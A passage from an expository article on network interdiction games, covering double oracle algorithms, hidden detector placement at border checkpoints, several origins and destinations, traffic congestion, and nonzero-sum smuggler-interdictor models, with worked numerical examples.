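The algorithm never added the middle route to the traveller's list. On a large map, it can ignore most paths in this way, including the very roundabout ones.

The gap shows how far the current strategies can be from equilibrium. The interdictor's current strategy guarantees a length no shorter than the one after the traveller's best response, and the traveller's current strategy guarantees a length no longer than the one after the interdictor's best response, so the value of the game lies between these two lengths. After the second round, for example, it is between 15 and 19.

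The gap also equals the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the other does not. So if the gap is at most *ε*, neither player can gain more than *ε*. Černý and colleagues state a looser guarantee of 2*ε*. In practice they stop at a gap of 0.1, since the last improvements may take many rounds and matter little to a driver.

McMahan and colleagues also tested a version that lists every sensor placement from the start and adds only paths. The double oracle was faster on every problem they tried. Ordinary linear programming was far slower than either. On the largest grid it solved, which had 92 possible sensor placements, it took 8,713 seconds and the double oracle took 18, partly because the linear programming software ran short of memory.

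### Why it must stop, and why it may take long

Each round either adds at least one new strategy or ends the algorithm. If both best responses are already on the lists, they are already part of the small game, so neither can improve on its value. The algorithm must eventually end because the game has finitely many strategies, but this guarantee is of little use on a large network. For the journey of 20 stages with five attacks, it only limits the algorithm to about 1.7 million rounds.

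The number of rounds can depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. On the three-route map, suppose the interdictor spends no more than necessary and responds to the short route by attacking only that route. The traveller then tries the middle route, the interdictor attacks only that one, and the algorithm takes five rounds instead of three. The gap goes from 9 to 7, back up to 9, then to 5 and 0. A program should therefore keep the best lower and upper bounds found so far.

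Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which the algorithm is extremely slow. In one, each player chooses a *k*-digit binary number, one digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly 1. At the only equilibrium, both players choose the largest number. The best response to any smaller number is the next number up, so an algorithm that starts at 0 has to go through every number. With 20 digits, that takes more than a million rounds. Each best response is unique, so a different tie-breaking rule wouldn't help, and even with a random starting point the expected number of rounds is proportional to 2ᵏ.

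A small equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the double oracle will find it quickly. Zhang and Sandholm's game has an equilibrium with one pure strategy per player, but the double oracle takes exponentially long to reach it. Route games have small equilibria too. In the delay model, the traveller never needs more paths than the network has arcs, and the interdictor needs at most one more set of attacks than that. The algorithm could therefore be slow for routing as well, but the example doesn't prove that it is, because its payoff depends on the whole number, whereas delays add up arc by arc. Zhang and Sandholm note that the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in enormous games.

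### Hidden detectors at checkpoints

Nehme studied the same budget problem for hidden radiation detectors. A smuggler picks one border checkpoint *j* and gets through with probability *p*(*j*) if there is no detector and *q*(*j*) if there is one. The smuggler's options are few enough to list, so only the interdictor's side needs special treatment.

Row generation, one of Nehme's methods, works like a double oracle, except that it gives the smuggler every checkpoint from the start and adds only detector placements, one at a time. In each round, a linear program finds the smuggler's best probabilities *y*(*j*) against the placements listed so far. The interdictor then finds the most damaging new placement by solving a knapsack problem in which checkpoint *j* has value [*p*(*j*) − *q*(*j*)]*y*(*j*). Unlike the formula with the added length, this value includes only the change the detector makes.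 On the three-route map, row generation would stop after two rounds instead of three, since the traveller would have the long route from the start.

If all detectors cost the same, the knapsack problem becomes trivial: the interdictor sorts the checkpoints by value and takes the top *b*, where *b* is the number of detectors. A general theorem on linear programs then implies that the whole game is solvable in polynomial time. Nehme also gives a linear program that finds the detector probabilities *x*(*j*) directly:

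minimise *θ*, subject to *θ* ≥ *p*(*j*) − [*p*(*j*) − *q*(*j*)]*x*(*j*) for every *j*, Σ *x*(*j*) = *b* and 0 ≤ *x*(*j*) ≤ 1

Here *θ* is the smuggler's best chance of getting through. The program relies on equal costs for the same reason the compact delay program does.

Nehme's other method, the weighted majority algorithm, has a limit on the number of rounds. It gives every checkpoint a weight, and the smuggler uses each checkpoint with probability proportional to its weight. In each round, the interdictor makes the best response to these probabilities. The algorithm then multiplies each checkpoint's weight by *β* raised to the power of the detection probability there, where *β* is a constant between 0 and 1. Checkpoints that the interdictor has just equipped lose the most weight, so the smuggler becomes more likely to use the others.

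After *R* rounds, each player's average strategy is close to optimal. With *n* checkpoints and a suitable *β*, the error is at most

√(2*L* ln *n*)/*R* + (ln *n*)/*R*

where *L* is an upper limit on the total of the detection probabilities, over all rounds, at the checkpoint where that total is smallest. *L* never needs to exceed *R*, so the error is at most √(2 ln *n*/*R*) + (ln *n*)/*R*. For 100 checkpoints, about 1,000 rounds guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 in the probability of getting through, and about 93,000 rounds guarantee 0.01. The number of possible placements doesn't appear in the formula. This is a much better guarantee than the double oracle has, but tens of thousands of rounds are a lot for a planner who needs a precise answer, especially if each round includes a knapsack problem.

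### From laser tag to city streets

Jain and colleagues applied the double oracle algorithm to city road networks after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The police had begun setting up a limited number of checkpoints around the city, and the model places them on roads between the coast, where attackers might land, and targets of different value. All checkpoints cost the same, but computing either player's best response is still NP-hard because more than one checkpoint on a path can catch the same attacker.

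Their algorithm, RUGGED, finds both best responses with integer programming, a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. The interdictor's program has a variable for each path on the attacker's list. This variable can reach 1 if the path has at least one checkpoint, but never more, so the program counts each interception only once. The attacker's program does the same for each set of checkpoints on the interdictor's list, and runs once per target.

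Solving the small games took far less time than finding the best responses. On one artificial network with 50 nodes and two checkpoints, RUGGED came within 1 per cent of the maximum target value after about 210 rounds, but took about 310 to finish. Jain and colleagues tried giving it a better start, for example with checkpoints on a minimum cut, but this made no significant difference and sometimes slowed it down because the lists were longer.

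RUGGED handled only the southern part of Mumbai. According to *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, a later double oracle method called SNARES found an optimal strategy for the city's road network, which has 9,503 nodes and 20,416 arcs. SNARES saves time by accepting strategies that merely improve on the current ones, which a quick heuristic can often find.

Another option is to approximate the answer. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, uses the fact that each extra checkpoint intercepts less new traffic when more are already in place. His algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time and guarantees the interdictor at least (1 − 1/*e*)², or about 40 per cent, of the best possible result. In his experiments, the results were close to optimal.

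A similar overlap makes it hard to interdict a flow of goods. In the version where all goods on a broken path are lost, breaking the path a second time gains nothing. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* proves that this version is NP-hard for any fixed number of attacked arcs that is two or more.

### Which cases are easy?

Hiding the attack can make the interdictor's problem easier or harder. With equal costs on a general network, finding the best visible set of delays is NP-hard, but a linear program finds the best hidden lottery. With unequal costs and parallel routes, the visible problem is easier. To force a traveller who sees the attacks to accept a length of at least 15, the interdictor has to attack every route shorter than 15. Checking whether the budget allows this only requires adding up the costs of those attacks, and there are only a few lengths to try. Hiding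 the attacks on the same routes leads to the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

In Nehme's results for detectors the smuggler can see, unequal costs do not change whether the problem is polynomial or NP-hard. If the interdictor knows the smuggler's origin, destination and cargo, the problem is polynomial with detectors at the borders of one or two countries, even with arbitrary costs, and NP-hard with three, even when every detector costs the same. If the interdictor knows only the probabilities of different smugglers and has a fixed budget, the problem is NP-hard even with one country and equal costs.

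For the simultaneous game, costs and overlapping captures make most of the difference:

| What the interdictor can do | Difficulty of the simultaneous game |
|---|---|
| Inspect one arc | Polynomial, by maximum flow |
| Inspect *k* arcs, when no arc has more than 1/*k* of the minimum cut's capacity | Polynomial, by maximum flow |
| Inspect several checkpoints of equal cost, with one on each route | Polynomial, by linear programming |
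| Inspect several checkpoints of unequal cost, with one on each route | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial |
| Inspect several arcs anywhere, when one capture is enough | Both players' best responses are NP-hard |
| Delay several arcs of equal cost | Polynomial, by the compact linear program |
| Delay arcs by any fraction, at any cost | Polynomial, by the same program with a budget |
| Delay whole arcs of unequal cost | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial |
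| Destroy one arc carrying a flow of goods | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| Destroy two or more arcs, when goods on a broken path are lost | NP-hard |

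## What changes with several origins and destinations?

Every game so far has had one origin and one destination, and both players knew them. But smugglers may have a choice of ports and markets, and a road planner has to consider trips between every pair of towns. The effect on the game depends mainly on how the endpoints of a journey are chosen. The traveller may choose them, outside constraints may fix how often the traveller uses each place, or the endpoints may be drawn at random and revealed only to the traveller.

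### The traveller chooses where to start and finish

If the traveller can combine any origin with any destination, the game is no harder than before. The modeller adds an artificial origin with an arc to each real one, and an artificial destination with an arc from each real one. The new arcs have zero length, and the interdictor can't inspect or attack them, so they have unlimited capacity in the flow version. The first and last arcs of the path now represent the choice of origin and destination. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* lists unknown origins and destinations among the cases it solves, and Machado and Sinotti call the construction the traditional one. A single inspector then inspects arcs in a minimum cut between all the origins and all the destinations. The same construction works in the delay model, so the three parallel routes in the earlier delay example could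 start at three ports and end in three cities without changing the results.

Adding an artificial origin and destination fails if only certain origin-destination pairs make sense. Suppose a one-way ring road runs from town X to Y to Z and back to X, with a bridge after each town. A smuggler can take one of three jobs: X to Z, Y to X or Z to Y. Each job crosses two of the three bridges. An interdictor who inspects one bridge at random, and catches anyone who crosses it, catches the smuggler two times in three. The smuggler can keep the risk from exceeding two in three by picking a job at random. With an artificial origin and destination, however, the smuggler could start and finish in X without crossing a bridge, so the risk in the model would be zero.

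The remedy is to keep a separate flow for each permitted pair and add the flows on each arc. A linear program can still find the equilibrium, but cuts no longer describe it. Stopping all three jobs requires closing two bridges, so the minimum-cut formula would give a capture probability of 1/2, but the interdictor can get 2/3 by choosing among all three bridges with equal probability.

### The shares are fixed in advance

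Machado and Sinotti study a traveller who must use each origin and each destination with a given frequency. Their intended application is illicit traffic, where an analyst may have estimates of how much each centre produces and consumes. If one region grows 80 per cent of a crop, 80 per cent of the shipments must start there, however closely the interdictor watches its roads. The traveller can still choose which origin supplies which destination, as long as these frequencies are met.

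This breaks the reduction to maximum flow, because the largest flow takes whatever each origin can send, and those amounts may be in the wrong proportions. Discarding the excess from one origin gives a valid strategy, but not necessarily the best one. Another way to restore an ordinary payoff table is to list the basic strategies that respect the shares, since every other such strategy is a mixture of these. In Machado and Sinotti's example, a network with 23 routes has more than 300 basic strategies.

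Their algorithm still uses maximum flows, but it limits how much each origin and destination can handle and tightens the limits step by step:

1. Divide the total capacity of the arcs leaving each origin by that origin's share. Do the same for the arcs entering each destination. The smallest result is the first upper bound *m* on the flow.
2. Add an artificial origin and destination, and give each artificial arc a capacity of *m* times the share of the place it serves.
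3. Find the maximum flow. Its value is the new *m*.
4. Return to step 2 until *m* stops falling.

The limits never exclude the best flow with the right shares, because that flow has a value of at most *m* and so needs at most *m* times the share on each artificial arc. When *m* stops falling, every artificial arc is full, so the flow has the right shares. The process may never end, but Machado and Sinotti prove that *m* then converges to the right value.

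Their example has 17 arcs. 80 per cent of journeys start at A and 20 per cent at B, while 75 per cent end at K and 25 per cent at L. The arcs leaving A have a total capacity of 48, which gives the first bound, 48/0.8 = 60.

| Round | Bound *m* | Limit on A | Limit on B | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 8.32 | 2.08 | 10.08 |
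| 5 | 10.08 | 8.064 | 2.016 | 10.016 |

The bounds converge to 10. Every route from A uses either arc E-F, with capacity 6, or arc E-G, with capacity 2, so A can send at most 8 units. B sends its limit each time. Each new bound is therefore 8 + 0.2*m*, where *m* is the previous bound, and its distance from 10 is a fifth of the previous distance. With a flow of 10, the interdictor catches the traveller 10 per cent of the time.

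The traveller uses four routes:

- A-E-F-K, 60 per cent of the time
- A-E-G-I-J-L, 20 per cent
- B-H-I-J-K, 15 per cent
- B-H-L, 5 per cent

Machado and Sinotti print the third route as ending at L, but that must be a mistake. If it ended there, only 60 per cent of journeys would reach K, and their table of arc flows shows the route's traffic going from J to K.

The required shares make the traveller much more likely to be caught. In the original network, the arcs B-H, E-F and E-G form a minimum cut with capacity 34 + 6 + 2 = 42, so a traveller without shares would be caught only about 2.4 per cent of the time. At most 8 of those 42 units can start at A, which is 19 per cent of the journeys instead of the required 80. Machado and Sinotti give the minimum cut as 20, which would mean a risk of 5 per cent, but their cut includes the artificial arc to B, whose capacity of 12 comes from the shares.

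The interdictor's plan changes even more. Against an unrestricted traveller, the interdictor inspects B-H 81 per cent of the time. Once the shares are fixed, the best plan is to ignore B-H and inspect E-F three-quarters of the time and E-G the rest. An inspection detects the traveller one time in six on E-F and one time in two on E-G, so travellers from A are caught with probability 1/8 whichever of the two edges they use. Travellers from B are never caught, and 80 per cent of journeys start at A, so the overall probability of being caught is 0.8 × 1/8 = 10 per cent, which matches the traveller's guarantee.

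Machado and Sinotti leave open how to recover the interdictor's strategy from their algorithm. A linear program with one variable per arc provides it directly:

minimise *v*, subject to *p*(*a*)*f*(*a*) ≤ *v* on every arc, with *f* a flow that sends out each origin's share and delivers each destination's share

The weights on the arc constraints are the interdictor's inspection probabilities. Machado and Sinotti mention that the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, could find the flow directly. Subtracting one route at a time then quickly turns the arc flows back into routes, as in the single-pair game, so their objection that this step would be laborious is a weak reason to avoid the linear program.

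The algorithm was fast enough in tests on a grid of 10 rows and 11 columns, with three origins, four destinations, 206 arcs and random capacities. The origin shares were 50, 35 and 15 per cent, and the destination shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Over 15 runs, it took an average of 1.5 seconds and about 16 rounds on a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4. In a sixteenth run, on a network with about 58,000 routes, the error was below 1 per cent by the fifth round and below 0.01 per cent by the twelfth. The final flow was 68, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.5 per cent, and the traveller needed at most 12 routes.

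Machado and Sinotti call these tests preliminary and give no general limit on the number of rounds. Their small example suggests that the algorithm might be slow when the only bottleneck is at an origin with little of the traffic. In the example, the error shrank to a fifth of its size each round because the bottleneck was at an origin with 80 per cent of the traffic. If the only bottleneck were at an origin with 10 per cent, each round would leave nine-tenths of the error, and gaining one decimal place of accuracy would take about 22 rounds.

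### Chance draws the pair and only the traveller learns it

An interdictor often faces many possible smugglers, each with a fixed origin and destination, without knowing which one will come next. Let *π*(*r*) be the probability of pair *r*, which both players know. The traveller learns the pair before choosing a path. With one inspector, the traveller's program resembles the one for fixed shares, but has a separate flow for each pair:

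minimise *v*, subject to *p*(*a*) Σ *f*ᵣ(*a*) ≤ *v* on every arc, where *f*ᵣ carries *π*(*r*) units from the origin of pair *r* to its destination

The traveller can no longer choose how origins and destinations are paired, so the risk is at least as high as with fixed shares alone. In the 17-arc example, the risk would be no higher if chance drew the origin and the destination independently. The four pairs would then have probabilities of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, the same as the frequencies of the four routes above, so the same strategies would remain optimal.

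To see what the interdictor loses by not knowing the pair, let *D*ᵣ(*x*) be the probability of capture on the safest path for pair *r* when the inspection plan is *x*. An interdictor who learned each pair in advance could choose a new plan for each one and would get

Σ *π*(*r*) [max over *x* of *D*ᵣ(*x*)]

An interdictor who doesn't know the pair has to choose a single plan for all of them and gets

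max over *x* of Σ *π*(*r*)*D*ᵣ(*x*)

The second amount is never larger than the first. They are equal only if some plan is best for every pair that can occur.

For example, suppose 70 per cent of smugglers are northern and can use either of two border crossings, while the rest are southern and can use either of two others. The interdictor has one hidden detector. A smuggler gets through an unguarded crossing with probability 0.9 and a guarded one with probability 0.3.

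| Who decides and who knows | Probability of getting through |
|---|---|
| The smuggler chooses among all four crossings | 0.75 |
| Chance picks north or south, and only the smuggler knows | 0.69 |
| Chance picks north or south, and both know | 0.60 |

In the first case, the interdictor has to spread the detector over four crossings. In the second, it's best to keep the detector in the north and split its time equally between the two crossings there. Northern smugglers then get through with probability 0.6 and southern ones with probability 0.9. An interdictor who knew the region could move the detector south for the 30 per cent of smugglers who cross there. The loss from not knowing the region grows with the number of separate regions. With ten equally likely regions of two crossings each, the interdictor would lose nine-tenths of the detector's benefit. But if all smugglers had the same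 choice of crossings and the same chances at each, knowing a smuggler's origin and destination wouldn't help the interdictor.

Nehme formulates this game for border checkpoints with any number of smuggler types. A type can include the cargo and its shielding as well as the origin and destination, so each type *r* has its own probabilities *p*ᵣ(*j*) and *q*ᵣ(*j*) of getting through checkpoint *j* without and with a detector. If all detectors cost the same and the interdictor has *b* of them, the program is

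minimise Σ *θ*(*r*)

subject to *θ*(*r*) ≥ *π*(*r*)[*p*ᵣ(*j*) − (*p*ᵣ(*j*) − *q*ᵣ(*j*))*x*(*j*)] for every type *r* and checkpoint *j*, Σ *x*(*j*) = *b* and 0 ≤ *x*(*j*) ≤ 1

Here *x*(*j*) is the probability that checkpoint *j* has a detector, and *θ*(*r*) is the contribution of type *r* to the overall probability of getting through. With one type, the program reduces to the earlier one for a single smuggler. Nehme's data for the land borders of the continental United States have 136 checkpoints and 140 origin-destination pairs, which would give a program with 276 variables and 19,041 main constraints that software can solve easily. Nehme's row-generation method still works when detectors have different costs. In the interdictor's knapsack problem, the value of each checkpoint is then its average benefit over all the types.

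*Stochastic network interdiction* studies the harder version, in which the interdictor installs visible detectors before the origin and destination are drawn at random. The work supported the Second Line of Defense, a joint programme of the US Department of Energy and Russian customs against nuclear smuggling.

Hiding the detectors also changes how much each additional one is worth. Nehme solved the visible version for the US borders and found that the smugglers' chances fell in jumps, because they can go around any cluster of checkpoints that has a gap. The chances dropped sharply with the 34th detector, which completed the coverage of the Mexican border. With 97 perfect detectors instead of 96, the optimal plan moved all the detectors in eastern Canada to western Canada, because the interdictor could now close every crossing west of Lake Huron as well as the whole Mexican border. No such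 jumps can occur in the hidden version with equal costs, because the minimum value of a linear program is a convex function of the budget. Each detector therefore reduces the smugglers' chances by no more than the one before. This gives a border agency that can afford only part of a cluster a strong reason to hide its detectors.

### Many travellers share the network

A road network carries trips between many origin-destination pairs at the same time. If the drivers don't slow each other down, the mathematics is the same as for a single trip whose pair is drawn at random. An attack that delays 60 per cent of the traffic by ten minutes causes the same average delay as one that delays a randomly chosen driver by ten minutes with probability 0.6. So *π*(*r*) can be either the probability of a pair or its share of the trips.

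In *Network Spot Checking Games*, Borndörfer, Buwaya and colleagues (2014) use this equivalence to plan toll inspections on German motorways. From 2005, lorries of twelve tonnes or more had to pay a toll by distance, enforced by 300 inspection vehicles. Drivers know roughly how often inspectors visit each section and may take detours to avoid them. This is the delay model with fines as penalties, where *w*(*a*) is the ordinary cost of arc *a*, *σ*(*a*) is the fine and *q*(*a*) is the probability of an inspection. The model allows a driver to be fined twice on one trip, which wouldn't happen on most toll roads, but Borndörfer and colleagues found that double inspections were very rare with a reasonable number of inspectors.

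At equilibrium, the inspectors maximise the total cost of the cheapest paths, weighted by the number of drivers on each pair. Let *d*ₛ(*i*) be the cheapest cost from origin *s* to node *i*, and let *n*(*s*, *t*) be the number of drivers going from *s* to *t*. The program is

maximise Σ *n*(*s*, *t*)*d*ₛ(*t*), summed over all pairs

subject to *d*ₛ(*j*) − *d*ₛ(*i*) ≤ *w*(*a*) + *σ*(*a*)*q*(*a*) for every origin *s* and every arc *a* from *i* to *j*, with *d*ₛ(*s*) = 0 and *q* a feasible inspection plan

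The program needs one set of costs per origin rather than one per origin-destination pair. In a network of 24 towns with trips between all of them, that means 24 sets instead of 552. The dual program gives the drivers' routes as a flow from each origin to all its destinations. The inspectors actually want to collect tolls and fines, which isn't exactly opposed to what the drivers want, but the equilibrium is the same as if it were, as long as the inspectors give some weight to fines.

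### Critical for whom?

A planner who uses an imaginary interdictor to find weak points has to decide whose trips the interdictor wants to delay. That choice can change which roads look critical. Suppose four towns, A, B, K and L, surround a junction, and two equally long roads connect each town to it. Every day, 60 drivers go from A to K, 20 from A to L, 15 from B to K and 5 from B to L. The interdictor can attack one road, which adds 6 minutes if the road is one of A's, 20 if it is one of B's, 7 if it is one of K's and 10 if it is one of L's.

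The drivers do best to split evenly between each town's two roads, so an attack there delays half of that town's traffic. The expected delay in driver-minutes is half the number of trips that count, times the delay:

| Trips that count | Attack at A | Attack at B | Attack at K | Attack at L | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to K only | 180 | 0 | 210 | 0 | K |
| All trips from A | 240 | 0 | 210 | 100 | A |
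| All trips from B | 0 | 200 | 52.5 | 25 | B |
| All trips to K | 180 | 150 | 262.5 | 0 | K |
| All trips to L | 60 | 50 | 0 | 125 | L |
| All trips | 240 | 200 | 262.5 | 125 | K |

For each town, some drivers would lose the most time from an attack there. An interdictor who counts all trips attacks K's roads, which have heavy traffic but short delays. A driver from B loses an average of 10 minutes from an attack at B and at most 3.5 from an attack at K, but too few people start at B to affect the total. A highway agency with a repair budget would reasonably count all trips, but a hospital or fire station needs to know which roads matter for its own journeys. In *Depot location in degradable transport networks*, Bell, Fonzone and Polyzoni use this second approach to place emergency depots in Sichuan, an earthquake-prone Chinese province. They imagine interdictors who each target a particular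 node.

### When drivers slow each other down

With congestion, many drivers are no longer equivalent to one traveller who chooses routes at random, because the travel time on a road depends on how many people use it. In *Risk-averse user equilibrium traffic assignment*, Bell and Cassir (2002) treat ordinary traffic as a game among drivers. At equilibrium, no driver can save time by changing route. They then add a "demon" for each origin-destination pair, who tries to make that pair's trips as slow as possible. The resulting traffic pattern is the one drivers would settle into if they all expected the worst.

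Later models often kept these assumptions and added that an attack halves a road's capacity. Szeto, O’Brien and O’Mahony (2009) relaxed them in *Measuring Network Reliability by considering Paradoxes*, letting demons attack any road and the loss of capacity vary. Their calculation also doesn't need a list of paths. They found that the measured reliability depends heavily on such assumptions, and that in some cases adding a road makes every driver worse off.

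That can't happen in a zero-sum game with a single traveller, because the traveller can ignore the new road, which makes any attack on it useless. With congestion, each driver may be tempted to take a road that slows everyone else. Suppose drivers go from *s* to *t* through either *a* or *b*. Roads *s*-*a* and *b*-*t* are narrow. Each takes 20 minutes if everyone uses it, and proportionally less with fewer drivers. Roads *a*-*t* and *s*-*b* are wide and always take 20 minutes. An interdictor attacks one road, adding 10 minutes to the time it takes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 10 minutes on the narrow road, 20 on the wide road and an average of 5 more because of the attack, for a total of 35.

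Now the city builds a very short link from *a* to *b*. At the new equilibrium, half the drivers take *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*, and a quarter stay on each of the old routes. Each narrow road carries three-quarters of the traffic and takes 15 minutes, and the interdictor attacks one or the other with even odds. A driver who uses the link takes both narrow roads and always meets the attack, so the trip takes 15 + 15 + 10 = 40 minutes. A driver on an old route meets it half the time, so the trip takes 15 + 20 + 5 = 40 minutes on average. No driver can do better by switching, yet the average trip is five minutes longer than before. In an interdiction game that ignores congestion, adding the link could not make drivers worse off.

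Shekar, Fiondella and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Method to Efficiently Assess the Vulnerability of a Dynamic Transportation*, let the number of trips between each pair of nodes change over time and look for the most critical combinations of road and time period. In each round, a traffic simulation routes the vehicles, and the interdictor then attacks each road with a probability proportional to its travel cost times its share of the traffic. This rule gives every road a score without a separate simulation for each possible closure, but it isn't a best response, which would concentrate on the most damaging targets. In a test with 500 vehicles traveling from one origin to one destination, the scores correlated strongly with the results of closing the roads one at a time.

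That agreement is better evidence for the method than the method's convergence is. Shekar and colleagues average the road costs over the rounds, and their test gives round *n* a weight of 1/*n*². The weights of all the rounds after the tenth add up to less than 0.1, so the averages would converge even if the two players were still far from equilibrium.

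## What changes when the two sides' aims are not exactly opposed?

Two players can be enemies without one's gain being exactly the other's loss. A terrorist group may prize a target whose destruction would harm the state relatively little, and the money an attacker spends on explosives does not benefit the convoy. Each player then has a separate payoff table. An equilibrium in mixed strategies still exists if both have finitely many pure strategies, as John Nash proved in 1950, but much of what the minimax theorem guarantees no longer holds.

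An extreme case on the two-route map shows how. The roads have lengths of 10 and 12, and a road crew takes the interdictor's place. The crew has to dig up one road, which adds 6 to its length, and wants the traveller to use the other. This game has three equilibria:

- The crew digs up the long road and the traveller takes the short one, for a length of 10.
- The crew digs up the short road and the traveller takes the long one, for a length of 12.
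- The crew digs up the short road with probability 2/3 and the traveller picks a road with even odds, for an average of 14.

So the game has no single value, and its equilibria aren't interchangeable. If the crew follows the second equilibrium and the traveller follows the first, they meet on the short road and the trip has length 16. A sign announcing the roadworks would prevent this, so both are worse off when the roadworks are kept secret.

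Equilibria also become harder to compute. The linear programs that solve zero-sum games don't work for two arbitrary payoff tables. *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (Dahan and Amin, 2016) cites the proof that finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method.

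### A smuggler who chooses among targets

Some network games avoid this difficulty even though the two sides value the outcome differently. Goldberg's *Nonzero-Sum Nonlinear Network Path Interdiction* (2015) presents one in which the interdictor divides an inspection resource among the arcs in any amounts. The smuggler picks an origin, a destination and a path between them, usually at random. The journal version, *Non-zero-sum nonlinear network path interdiction with an application to inspection* (2017), considers a terrorist organisation that can move people, money or weapons to any of several targets.

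Let *x*(*a*) be the resource on arc *a*, and *g*ₐ(*x*(*a*)) the smuggler's chance of crossing that arc undetected, which falls as *x*(*a*) rises. If detections on different arcs are independent, the chance of getting through a whole path is the product of the *g*ₐ along it. Let *V*(*r*) be what the smuggler gains by completing a journey for origin-destination pair *r*, and *L*(*r*) what the interdictor then loses. The smuggler wants to maximise

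*V*(*r*) × Π *g*ₐ(*x*(*a*)), multiplied over the arcs *a* on the path

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, as they did for Nehme's radiation detectors. If the length of an arc is −ln *g*ₐ(*x*(*a*)), the smuggler's problem is to minimise

Σ [−ln *g*ₐ(*x*(*a*))] − ln *V*(*r*), summed over the arcs *a* on the path

An arc that the smuggler gets across half the time has length 0.69, and one that the smuggler always gets across has length 0. A target's value acts like a final arc, shorter for more valuable targets, so the smuggler's best response is still a shortest path.

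Small differences in these lengths mean large differences in risk. CVXPY's *Allocating interdiction effort to catch a smuggler*, a software tutorial, covers the zero-sum version in which the smuggler sees the allocation. On a grid of 100 nodes, spreading the resource evenly gives the smuggler's safest path a length of 5.06, and the smuggler gets through 0.63 per cent of the time. The best allocation of the same total, with a cap on each arc, raises the length to about 22.3, little more than four times as long, and makes the chance of getting through about 30 million times smaller.

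The simplest case is exponential evasion, where *g*ₐ = exp(−*λ*(*a*)*x*(*a*)) and *λ*(*a*) measures how effective inspection is on the arc. The length of the arc is then *λ*(*a*)*x*(*a*), which is linear in the resource. With *B* units to spend, the interdictor can find an equilibrium plan by making the smuggler's best option as poor as possible:

maximise *t*, subject to *t* ≤ Σ *λ*(*a*)*x*(*a*) − ln *V*(*r*) for every pair *r* and every path between its endpoints, Σ *x*(*a*) ≤ *B* and every *x*(*a*) ≥ 0

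This is a linear program. Like the compact program for delays, it can use distances between nodes instead of a list of paths. It doesn't include the interdictor's own losses.

The losses enter through the smuggler's strategy. The program's dual gives each path *P* a weight *z*(*P*), and the smuggler takes the path with probability proportional to

*z*(*P*)*V*(*r*)/*L*(*r*)

To see why, suppose the interdictor moves a little resource to arc *a*. For each path *r* that uses *a*, multiply the path's probability by the loss *L*(*r*) and the chance of getting through. The expected loss falls at a rate of *λ*(*a*) times the sum of these products. At equilibrium, every path the smuggler uses offers the same expected gain, so the chance of getting through is proportional to 1/*V*(*r*). Multiplying this by the loss gives a factor of *L*(*r*)/*V*(*r*), which cancels the factor *V*(*r*)/*L*(*r*) in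 the path's probability. The rate is therefore proportional to *λ*(*a*) times the total weight of the paths through *a*. By linear programming duality, this rate is equal on every arc that has any resource and no higher on the others, so moving resource can't reduce the loss.

In this model the equilibria are interchangeable and the smuggler's expected gain is the same in all of them, but the interdictor's expected loss may differ. Suppose two targets lie behind the same checkpoint and are worth the same to the smuggler, but the interdictor's loss is 3 for one and 5 for the other. The smuggler is indifferent between them, and the interdictor cannot influence the choice.

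The results also cover log-convex evasion functions, for which the logarithm of *g*ₐ is a convex function of the resource. Each extra unit of resource then lengthens the arc by no more than the unit before. The function 1/(1 + *x*) is log-convex, but the evasion function of a checkpoint that detects nobody until it has a second officer is not. Under log-convexity, the interdictor's problem is a convex program, which software can generally solve only to within a chosen error. *Non-zero-sum nonlinear network path interdiction with an application to inspection* therefore gives an exact equilibrium for exponential evasion and an approximate one for general log-convex evasion, both in polynomial time.

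The paper lists the ellipsoid method among its keywords. This method needs only a routine that finds a violated constraint, not a full list of constraints, and here a shortest-path calculation can serve as that routine. *Budgeted Adversarial Network Resource Utilization Games* describes the method as computationally heavy, although it runs in polynomial time.

### Two targets and one unit of resource

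One example has two separate targets, each at the end of a single arc. If the smuggler reaches the first, the smuggler gains 4 and the interdictor loses 3. If the smuggler reaches the second, the smuggler gains 2 and the interdictor loses 5. The chance of evasion is exp(−*x*) on each arc, and the interdictor has one unit of resource.

If the interdictor puts *x* on the first target and 1 − *x* on the second, the smuggler is indifferent between them when

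4 exp(−*x*) = 2 exp(−(1 − *x*))

Taking logarithms gives *x* = (1 + ln 2)/2, or about 0.847. The smuggler gets through 43 per cent of the time at the first target and 86 per cent at the second, so either choice has an expected gain of 1.72.

Let *q* be the probability that the smuggler chooses the first target. The interdictor has no reason to move any resource when the marginal benefit is the same at both:

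3*q* exp(−0.847) = 5(1 − *q*) exp(−0.153)

This gives *q* = 10/13, or about 0.77, and an expected loss of 1.98. The ratio of the smuggler's gain to the interdictor's loss is 4/3 at one target and 2/5 at the other. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 10/3, which equals the odds *q*/(1 − *q*).

The interdictor puts most of the resource on the target that it minds losing less. Its split depends only on the smuggler's values, while how often the smuggler chooses each target depends on both players' values. If losing the second target became twice as bad for the interdictor, the split wouldn't change, but the smuggler would go there only 13 per cent of the time instead of 23, because at 23 per cent the interdictor would want to move resource there.

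Only the smuggler randomises, since one journey can't be divided between two targets as the interdictor's resource can. The interdictor could instead put the whole unit on the first target with probability 0.847 and on the second otherwise, which would use the same resource on average. But because exp(−*x*) is convex, this would raise the smuggler's chances of getting through from 43 to 46 per cent at the first target and from 86 to 90 per cent at the second.

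In a zero-sum game, neither player could gain by announcing a strategy. Here both could:

| What the players know | Resource on the first target | Chance that the smuggler chooses it | Smuggler's gain | Interdictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
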